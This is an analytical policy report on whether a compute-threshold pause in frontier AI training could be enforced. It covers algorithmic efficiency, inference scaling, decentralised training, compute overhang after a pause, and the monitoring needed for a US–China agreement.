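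Whether a ceiling applies to this work depends on whether regulators count the base model's compute. Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train their base models. With Epoch's highest estimate for GPT-4o, that comes to at most 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of new computation, which is less than GPT-4's total. If regulators added the base model's compute, the ceiling would cover this work, but it would also prohibit almost any further training of a current frontier model, including small fixes. The 2023 letter had left laboratories free to refine their existing systems.

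A company can also leave the model unchanged and use more compute on each question, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in this kind of inference could derail regulation based on training compute. Such regulation assumes that the size of the training run shows roughly how capable a system will be. If capability also depends on how much compute is used to answer each question, a model below the training-compute ceiling can perform like one above it.

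Ord treated inference inside the laboratory as a separate case with less certain effects. A developer could use long inference runs to solve many problems, train the model to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. Most of the computation in this loop is inference, so a limit on training FLOP might barely restrict it. The gains could level off after a few rounds. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, is worded more cautiously.

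Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the literature and finds agreement that training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine but aren't enough on their own. The hardware for this route is also growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold over the year, compared with 2.6-fold for total compute. The first figure is higher because it also reflects improvements in memory and in the links between chips.

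A limit on run size is hardest to apply to AI research done by AI systems. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing machine-learning experiments on a budget of 40 GPU-hours. If the GPUs were H100s, that is less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 for how efficiently it used compute, on a scale where the experts are at 1. The confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. GPT-4 scored 0.03, and progress sped up sharply around December 2025.

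Short experiments are only one part of research, and evidence from real projects is thinner. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. In the same collection, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could run into limits because somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. An AI system that speeds up research modestly would still weaken the rule, since better methods reduce the compute needed for the next model.

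### Three years under a fixed ceiling

The rate of algorithmic progress determines how quickly a fixed threshold erodes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years:

FLOP needed = FLOP needed today ÷ *r*ᵗ

Estimates of *r* range from 2 to 60. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the model that reached each capability level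 with the least compute.

The table applies several rates to a capability that takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today. The last column shows how many H100s a 90-day run at 35 percent utilisation would need to reach it. The current number is about 7,800.

| Yearly gain | Basis | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09× | Only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 |
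| 2× | Low end of Ho's range | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 980 |
| 3× | Close to the 2012–2023 trend | 7.8 × 10²³ | 290 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 2.1 × 10²² | 8 |
| 50× | High end of Ho's range | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1, for about 6 days |

By Ho's best guess, a single server with eight chips could do three years from now what takes a cluster of thousands today. No inspectorate could keep track of every such server. Even if training methods became only three times as efficient each year, a developer in 2029 could stay just under the ceiling and match a run that would take 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, slightly more than Grok 4's. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that they would also have to monitor ever smaller amounts of hardware to detect the same capability.

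The first row comes from research that casts doubt on the faster rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gains that did not depend on scale totaled only about 2.6-fold over eleven years. If this is right, a cap on the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, and the threshold would weaken much more slowly.

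That is probably too optimistic for a regulator. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for large models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better data and reinforcement learning. Better data may explain much of the recent progress, especially data produced by a stronger model. Training on such data is called distillation. In an early example, a small language model kept 97 percent of the stronger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

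However, distillation requires an existing model to learn from. Under a ban, developers could keep distilling the strongest existing models, so the cost of today's capabilities would probably continue to fall fast. But they would have no stronger model to distill, which would make it harder to go beyond the present frontier with small runs.

The letter called for a pause of only six months, and the erosion over that period is much smaller. A tenfold yearly gain amounts to about threefold in half a year, and a threefold yearly gain to about 1.7-fold. The erosion becomes serious if the pause is extended for years.

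### Training across many sites

A developer might also try to hide a large run by splitting it so that no single cluster attracts attention. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs spread over several large clusters from runs that use hardware contributed by volunteers. Both kinds are harder to detect and shut down than a run on a single cluster.

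The first arrangement looks practical for large companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A limit on total FLOP would apply equally to such a run, but inspectors would need records from every site to calculate the total.

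Training over the ordinary internet is harder because the connections are slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train over typical home connections if the computers exchanged updates after every step. Researchers avoid this by letting each computer work alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its results, which wastes some computation. Going from one group of machines to eight reduces performance as much as a 1.5-fold cut in compute would, and 10,000 groups might need six times as much compute as a single data center.

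By the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, four times as fast as that of frontier runs, but Epoch AI considers it unlikely that they will catch up this decade. The bandwidth problem looks solvable, but assembling enough chips is harder because companies with many chips can train more cheaply in their own data centers.

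GPT-4's level is much easier to reach. Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. At that speed it would need roughly 270 days to perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not counting losses from slow connections. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was nearly three times as fast at its peak and could have done the same computation in about 100 days. Reinforcement learning suits such networks particularly well because volunteers can generate the model's attempts separately. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, has used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model.

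Governments would have some countermeasures. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might evade the providers' checks.

### What the leaders would lose

None of these loopholes fully replaces a leading company's next large training run. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separated the effects of compute, shared algorithmic progress and each company's own methods. The training compute of the top models had risen nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from better methods. Efficiency mattered much more for small models, so better methods do more to help followers reach an existing level of capability with less compute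 than to advance the frontier.

Frontier training runs also remain very large. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest run of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. At 16-bit precision and 35 percent utilisation, this run would take 87 days on 500,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly as long as GPT-4's training took on its own cluster. The same run would take about a year and a half on Horinger and fifteen years on GPT-4's cluster. Developers have used the new hardware mainly to train bigger models, and the leaders still need months on some of the largest clusters.

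Cost further limits who could do the largest runs. At the rental prices used for the GPT-4-size run, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost between $1.6 billion and $3.1 billion. Cottier and colleagues similarly forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 and that only the best-funded organisations could pay for them.

A freeze at the current frontier would therefore be far easier to enforce than a return to GPT-4's level, because inspectors could concentrate on the few sites capable of training models beyond that frontier. Laboratories could still improve their existing models with reinforcement learning and inference, so progress would slow but not stop. Barnett sees a strong reason to intervene before training, since a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. But he expects that restraining AI for more than a few months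 would also require restricting some research. Inspectors would then have to track what researchers are working on as well as where the chips are, which would be much harder if an AI system could do the research itself.

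## Does a pause store up a sudden jump if construction continues?

If new data centers kept opening during a freeze at the current frontier, a compute overhang could build up. Critics of a pause argue that developers would advance too quickly for anyone to manage once the pause ended. The strength of this argument depends mainly on how fast compute grows during the pause and how developers use it afterwards.

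### The argument in 2023

OpenAI made an early version of the argument a month before the letter, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The signatories found the remark about limiting the growth of compute in the same essay. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman considered when AGI would arrive and how fast it would then lead to much more powerful successors, a process known as takeoff. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he called an early arrival and a slow takeoff the safest combination, and said an early arrival would make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

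Readers of that post were puzzled. One said that if AGI arrived very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to add compute, so the overhang would be large. Another thought Altman meant that after a ten-year delay the same system might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader answered that ten years of steady work differs from ten years of no work followed by a quick build. The end of a pause would resemble only the second case.

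Altman's later plans were also in tension with his argument. In early 2024, according to Epoch AI, he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. More chips would mean a larger overhang, as the forum post *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objected. His plans cast doubt on how much weight he gave the argument, but they don't show that it is wrong.

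Nora Belrose developed it more fully in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Her reasoning has four steps:

1. A pause stops work on more capable models but not the development and production of chips.
2. The compute available for training therefore rises while the best model stays the same.
3. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this compute at once, and capability rises abruptly.
4. Researchers then have less time to study each model and correct its faults before the next one appears.

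Belrose noted that the 2023 letter did not cover hardware research, which is politically hard to stop because people also use the chips for games and science. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would rise 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she expected politics to make the process hasty.

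The fourth step matters most for safety. Belrose thinks developers learn to control AI by testing one generation and using it to help with the next, so she believes almost all the risk of catastrophe comes from scenarios where this cycle breaks down. A pause would also limit safety researchers to older models.

Other technologies are a weak guide to whether an AI pause would store up a sudden jump. A comment on the AI Impacts blog suggests that many of them never develop an overhang because progress depends on research into the technology itself. AI progress may depend more on compute, which gets cheaper even if frontier development stops.

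### A worked example

Belrose's figures describe what a fixed budget can buy. Since 2023, budgets have grown much faster than chips have improved, so the overhang could now build up more quickly. Suppose that compute doubles every six months and that the speed of AI research rises with the square root of compute. The economist Li Gan uses these assumptions in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. After a pause of *P* months:

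compute = starting compute × 2^(P/6)

research speed = starting speed × 2^(P/12)

A six-month pause ends with twice the compute and 1.4 times the research speed it began with, while a five-year pause ends with about 1,000 times the compute and 32 times the speed.

The same assumptions show how steep the catch-up would be. Take a stretch of research that would last *N* months if nobody paused. After the pause it lasts:

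months needed = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(N/12) − 1) ÷ 2^(P/12)]

If construction continues during a six-month pause, 18 months of research would take 14.4 months after the restart. The developer would make up most of the lost time and finish only 2.4 months later than without a pause. A five-year pause would delay the end of the same research by about three and a half years, but the developer would then complete all 18 months' worth in about one month.

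| Yearly growth of compute | Length of pause | Compute at the end | Research speed | Time for 18 months of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (doubles every six months) | 6 months | 2× | 1.4× | 14.4 months |
| 4× | 5 years | 1,024× | 32× | 1 month |
| 2.6× (total AI compute in 2026) | 6 months | 1.6× | 1.3× | 15.1 months |
| 2.6× | 5 years | 119× | 11× | 2.3 months |
| 1.3× (Belrose's hardware trend, fixed budget) | 6 months | 1.15× | 1.07× | 16.9 months |
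| 1.3× | 5 years | 4× | 2× | 9.5 months |

A six-month doubling time means fourfold growth a year, which is faster than the industry as a whole has grown recently. The world's total computing power tripled in 2025 and then grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. According to Epoch AI, the new capacity that suppliers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's computing power did grow about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, also according to Epoch AI.

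The choice of growth rate makes little difference for a six-month pause, but it changes the result almost ninefold for a five-year one. The fastest rate is not physically plausible over five years, because it would increase the stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents roughly a thousandfold, to 51 billion. At Colossus 2's power consumption per unit of compute, that many would draw about 43,000 gigawatts, nearly 4,000 times New York City's peak demand. More efficient chips would reduce this, but not by enough to make it plausible.

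The square-root relationship between compute and research speed is a judgment about diminishing returns, not a measurement. If research speed rose with the cube root of compute instead, a thousandfold increase in compute would make research only ten times as fast. The example also leaves out better methods discovered during the pause, which would make progress faster after the restart.

### Bostrom's case for pausing late

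The philosopher Nick Bostrom approaches the question from the other side, by asking how long people alive today should want to wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people continue to die of causes that a successful superintelligence might cure. In his basic model the best delay in years is:

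delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p₀* is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, set by Bostrom at 2.5 percent, and *m₁* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07 percent. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 percent and a little over nine years for 50 percent.

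Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects rapid gains once an AGI exists but before its developers deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years.

None of these models includes compute. The overhang appears only in Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong. He warns that hardware and algorithms might improve during a pause and cause an explosive advance afterwards. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware. His preferred pause would be too short for much compute to accumulate, but it would begin when the most dangerous system already existed.

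He says the models do not support any particular policy. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still expected people to cite the paper as general support for acceleration, even though it sets aside most moral and practical problems. The reply was that working out what one limited perspective implies can still be worthwhile.

### When the restart makes development safer

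Gan includes growing compute directly and reaches a result that seems to contradict the overhang argument. The scenario begins when AI can take over the work of programmers and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top human experts. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 75 percent. The danger at any moment is:

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

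*F* is the current model's capability and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The term *h* is the harm a model can do while development stands still, so it builds up for as long as the developer stays at that level of capability. The term *k* is the danger of moving to a more capable model. Gan makes this danger proportional to speed, so a developer who advances twice as fast faces twice the danger per month for half as long.

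Suppose that safety research achieves nothing, so *S* stays at zero. The total danger from advancing is then the same on every path from the first model to the last, and only the time spent with each model can change the overall danger. A 12-month pause at the start adds 12 months with the least dangerous model. Compute quadruples during the pause, so the developer covers the rest of the scenario in about 11 months instead of 18 and spends less time with the more dangerous models.

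In Gan's units of accumulated danger, waiting adds 0.028 and the faster development afterwards subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent. If compute did not grow, the same pause would raise the risk, because development afterwards would be no faster and so would not offset the danger added by waiting.

The pause breaks even if it starts at month 12.8, and starting any later raises the risk. The time saved after a later pause is worth about as much as before, but the developer has a more dangerous model while it waits. Starting at month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points. Bostrom's preferred timing would therefore be harmful in this version of the scenario, though he recommends it because he expects safety research to be especially productive then.

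The early-pause result does not refute Belrose, because it assumes that rapid development is no more dangerous per step than slow development, and she denies this. Gan acknowledges that if danger rose more than proportionally with speed, catching up quickly could make an early pause harmful too.

Several other assumptions limit how useful the result is to a government. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule and that the danger ends when the final model arrives. The 75 percent figure, the length of the scenario and the growth rates are judgments. The threshold of 12.8 months should therefore not serve as a date for policy. Gan also leaves out rival developers, but covers agreements between countries in a November 2026 paper.

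### Using the time and controlling the restart

Most advocates want a pause because they expect safety research to make progress. When Gan allows for this, a pause has much larger effects. A year-long pause at the start, with research compute moved into safety work, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the developer then returns to the original pace of development. If a similar pause begins at month 1.5 and the developer afterwards uses the full share of compute for research, the risk is 20 percent.

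After a pause, a developer could resume capability research at its original pace with a smaller share of its chips. If half of its chips did this research before the pause, an eighth could do the same work a year later, because the total has quadrupled. The rest could serve customers or do safety research. A rule that limited capability research after the pause could therefore prevent the jump even if construction had never slowed.

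Such a rule would need close supervision because the unused chips would be ready to use. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, so a developer might label capability research as safety research. The rule would also face the political pressure that Belrose expected at the end of a pause.

The large benefits depend on an optimistic view of safety research. Gan set the productivity of that research so that a year-long pause without compute growth would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, a target taken from the AI Futures Project. This means danger falls by 8.3 percent each month. Belrose would expect much less from a pause. She argues that alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, produced little before 2020 because researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on.

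Gan also tested the case for waiting until better models are available. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to begin the pause moves to month 9.2. Even under these conditions, which favour Bostrom's advice, waiting until then gains only about 3 percentage points over pausing immediately.

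A pause could also cover the chips themselves. Bostrom describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If states enforced the ban, hardly any overhang could build up, but they would have to suppress far more activity than the 2023 letter covered.

If a pause limited only hardware, better methods would still accumulate. The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* divides the overhang into unspent investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and concludes that reducing one increases the others. If methods improved threefold a year, five years of progress would be equivalent to a 243-fold increase in compute, though a ban on larger training runs might slow that improvement.

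### Would the chips keep coming?

Gan's assumption that compute grows regardless of the rule is open to challenge. Chipmakers and data-center owners plan around expected demand, and a pause would remove one of its main sources. They could not react immediately, however. An analysis by Epoch AI, based on data up to mid-2025, estimates how long the main stages of expansion take:

| Stage | Typical time |
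|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| Re-equipping a chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Most of the capacity that opened during a six-month pause would come from projects already under way, and cancellations would mainly reduce capacity after the pause ended. In a pause of several years, falling demand would have time to slow construction. Epoch expects investors to expand in stages, checking what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next. If no new generation appeared, investors would have less evidence that further expansion was worthwhile.

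Companies would still want chips to run existing models. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argued that demand for compute had overtaken supply. AI agents, which can work for hours on a single instruction, use far more compute than ordinary chatbots. Anthropic was tightening its usage limits, and rents for H100s were rising sharply even though the chips were four years old.

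Newman uses "overhang" differently, to mean the spare capacity that let AI companies grow quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At that time, chip factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Large amounts of digital text were available for training, and most office work already took place on computers. The shortage he describes shows that this spare capacity is running out, but it doesn't rebut the argument that a pause would store up a sudden jump if construction continued.

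Because chips are in short supply, few would stand idle during a pause. Customers would take those that developers no longer needed for training. The restart might then be more gradual, since a developer would have to withdraw compute from paying customers to begin a very large run. But demand from those customers would also give companies a reason to keep building data centers, and developers willing to lose those sales could still catch up rapidly.

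It counts more heavily against the thousandfold figure. Newman cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. He also reports the conventional view that AI will take up most advanced chip production by 2030. Chipmakers could then no longer increase the supply for AI by shifting capacity from other products. Newman expects this to slow AI progress but not stop it.

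Ageing chips would reduce the overhang only slightly while construction continued, because if total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up less than 6 percent of it. If construction stopped as well, ageing would matter a great deal. Companies used to expect a chip to stay useful for three to five years, so after a five-year halt in production much of the present stock would be near or past the end of its life. The rising rents for old H100s suggest, though, that owners would keep them running longer if they had no replacements.

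Longer construction times may also slow compute growth even without a pause. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Simply extrapolating that growth gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer construction times would delay it to about 2035. Epoch said the effect could be half as large.

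So far the slowdown is hard to see. SpaceXAI took about 16 months to bring Colossus 2 past a million H100-equivalents, near the fast end of Epoch AI's estimate of one to three years for such sites. Epoch finds some sign that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of Nvidia chips. The largest delays in the forecast come from building new chip factories, a stage the industry may not yet have reached.

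Even if Epoch is right about the slowdown, a long pause would end in a rapid catch-up. Reaching a trillion dollars in 2035 would require the value of OpenAI's compute to grow about 50% a year. With the chip improvements Belrose assumed, computing power would roughly double each year. A five-year pause would then end with 32 times the compute and nearly six times the research speed, and developers could complete 18 months of research in about four months.

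## How does growing compute affect an agreement between the United States and China?

A country that cheated during a pause could use the compute that had accumulated since the pause began. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore hold only while each could discover the other's secret program and respond in time, and they would have less time to do so as compute grew.

Each government also has a reason not to stop alone. Fortune (2026) reports a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and mentions experts who suggest a deal like nuclear arms agreements, with verification and limits on both sides. A Fudan University (Shanghai) analysis of Anthropic's idea for a conditional pause also concludes that both countries would have to take part.

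### How long could one country pause alone?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. One country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower advances through its own research, which speeds up as it gets more compute and better models. It also learns from the leader (diffusion), for example by reading the leader's publications or distilling its models. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the gap each month.

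If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the halted leader. For a constant research speed *a* and an initial gap *G*:

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Gan used the six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project to infer the strength of diffusion. At that strength, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and diffusion initially accounts for 81 percent of its progress. This share is modeled rather than measured, and it is sensitive to the assumed lag. In a simpler version with constant research speed, the same catch-up time implies a share of 94 percent for a follower four months behind and 58 percent for one eight months behind.

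The leader in this example could stop for 12 months before the follower caught up, twice the length of its six-month lead. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader first spends 12 months on safety research, the probability falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length.

These figures assume that the first country to complete the scenario also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by shutting down its program. If the follower also completes the scenario, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 percent. Most of the benefit of a unilateral pause therefore depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other.

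Slowing down without stopping can increase the total risk of catastrophe. In the scenario, a cap on monthly risk lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe, considered alone, from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the combined probability for the leader and follower from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most near the end of the scenario, so the follower can catch up when models are most dangerous.

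### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

When both countries stop, the capability gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. If compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, the rule used in Gan's earlier paper, a secret program that starts after a year of compliance does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

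If one country cheats, the other has to find out and restart its own development before the catch-up time runs out. The time available for finding out, which Gan calls the response window, is the catch-up time minus the time a restart takes. A promise to detect cheating within a year would be just good enough on the first day of the agreement. In month 12, discovering the cheating ten months after it began would be too late.

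Whether the countries would accept enough monitoring depends on what they expect to gain. Gan gives each country the same payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs combine the value of survival, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing regardless of what the other does, although both countries prefer both pausing to both advancing.

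Monitoring can change this. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would detect a secret program, in findings per month, and *w* the response window. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), and once that happens both countries race. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

*T* is the payoff for successful cheating, *C* for a joint pause and *R* for a race, and *η* is the cost of monitoring, set at 27 per unit. The first condition makes cheating unattractive, and the second keeps the cost of monitoring below what each country gains from cooperating. With Gan's numbers, *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w* and at most 0.056, which is possible only if the window, *w*, is at least 6.89 months. If a restart takes no time, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9.

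| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the agreement would be worth less to each country than racing, which has a value of 1.0. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which inspectors count chips and audit data centers, requires a five-year pause.

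Deterrence in this sense is weak. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program in time. That is enough that cheating would, on average, do a government more harm than good, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Limiting its chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Defence ministries would probably want something closer to the stricter standard.

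### Which inputs matter most?

Gan describes the example as illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates are therefore not forecasts, but changing one input at a time shows how each affects them.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
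| A restart takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold a year | about 26 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The scenario takes 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never holds |

The date depends most on the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute. After month 31.8, the example's 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the agreement would not fail even then.

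The row for 2.6-fold growth, the rate for total AI compute in 2026, comes from solving Gan's equations again with the same lag and initial catch-up time. The slower growth adds about seven months. If the follower's compute stopped growing, its catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the agreement would not expire for this reason.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk that remains during a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the assumed 10 percent raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6 and lowers the shortest workable window to 5.44 months. The gain disappears if inspecting the safety programs raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

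If a follower six months behind had equal compute, it would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That rules out an agreement at the original cost. At half the cost, the shortest workable window is 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

The result also depends on how dangerous governments believe a race to be. The payoffs assume a 40 percent risk, half the 80 percent in Gan's own scenario. If the governments accepted the scenario's figures, a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research gradually makes a race survivable, so the agreement could work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation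 is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Gan's most questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a rival passes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits 36 months. But the leader still completes the scenario first, in month 39.6, because it has far more research capacity. The follower's breakout would succeed only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for instance in a military confrontation.

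### China's smaller stock of chips

Gan's follower is much weaker than China appears to be. Its own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. But China has roughly 8 to 14 percent as much AI compute as the United States, depending on whether one counts the chips Chinese companies own or all the chips that have ended up in the country. Under the square-root rule, China's own research would be 28 to 37 percent as fast as America's.

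Two of Gan's variations lie close to this range. At the start of the pause, a follower whose own research runs at 27 percent of the leader's speed would need 9.1 months to catch up, and the agreement would hold through month 8.0. At 42 percent, the follower would need 7.6 months, and the agreement would hold through month 2.5. If national compute is the measure, the American response window would therefore be shorter than in the main example, and the agreement would end within eight months unless monitoring became cheaper.

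A secret Chinese program could use only the chips that inspectors didn't know about, and hiding enough of them would be difficult. If the program needed 1.7 percent of the American total at the end of 2026, it would have to hide more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, seven or eight times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. If it needed the same share of a single leading laboratory's compute, say 5 million H100-equivalents, it would have to hide about 85,000, or roughly one Horinger. Analysts found Horinger on satellite images, but Huawei had not hidden it from treaty inspectors, so a deliberately hidden site could be harder to find.

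China's shortage of chips makes a pause safer for the United States. With fewer chips, China would do its own research more slowly, take longer to catch up, and be less likely to stay ahead after a successful breakout. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the United States might not need an agreement in the short term if export controls and very strong security for its models preserved its lead. It could then restrain its own companies through domestic law.

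In testimony to the US Senate, Anthropic called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap (Chhabra 2025). In Gan's simulations, diffusion from the leader to the follower matters at least as much. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and this would take a 44 percent cut in compute if research speed scales with the square root of compute. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Chhabra also described Anthropic's ban on customers majority-owned by companies from restricted regions such as China. The ban is aimed partly at limiting diffusion.

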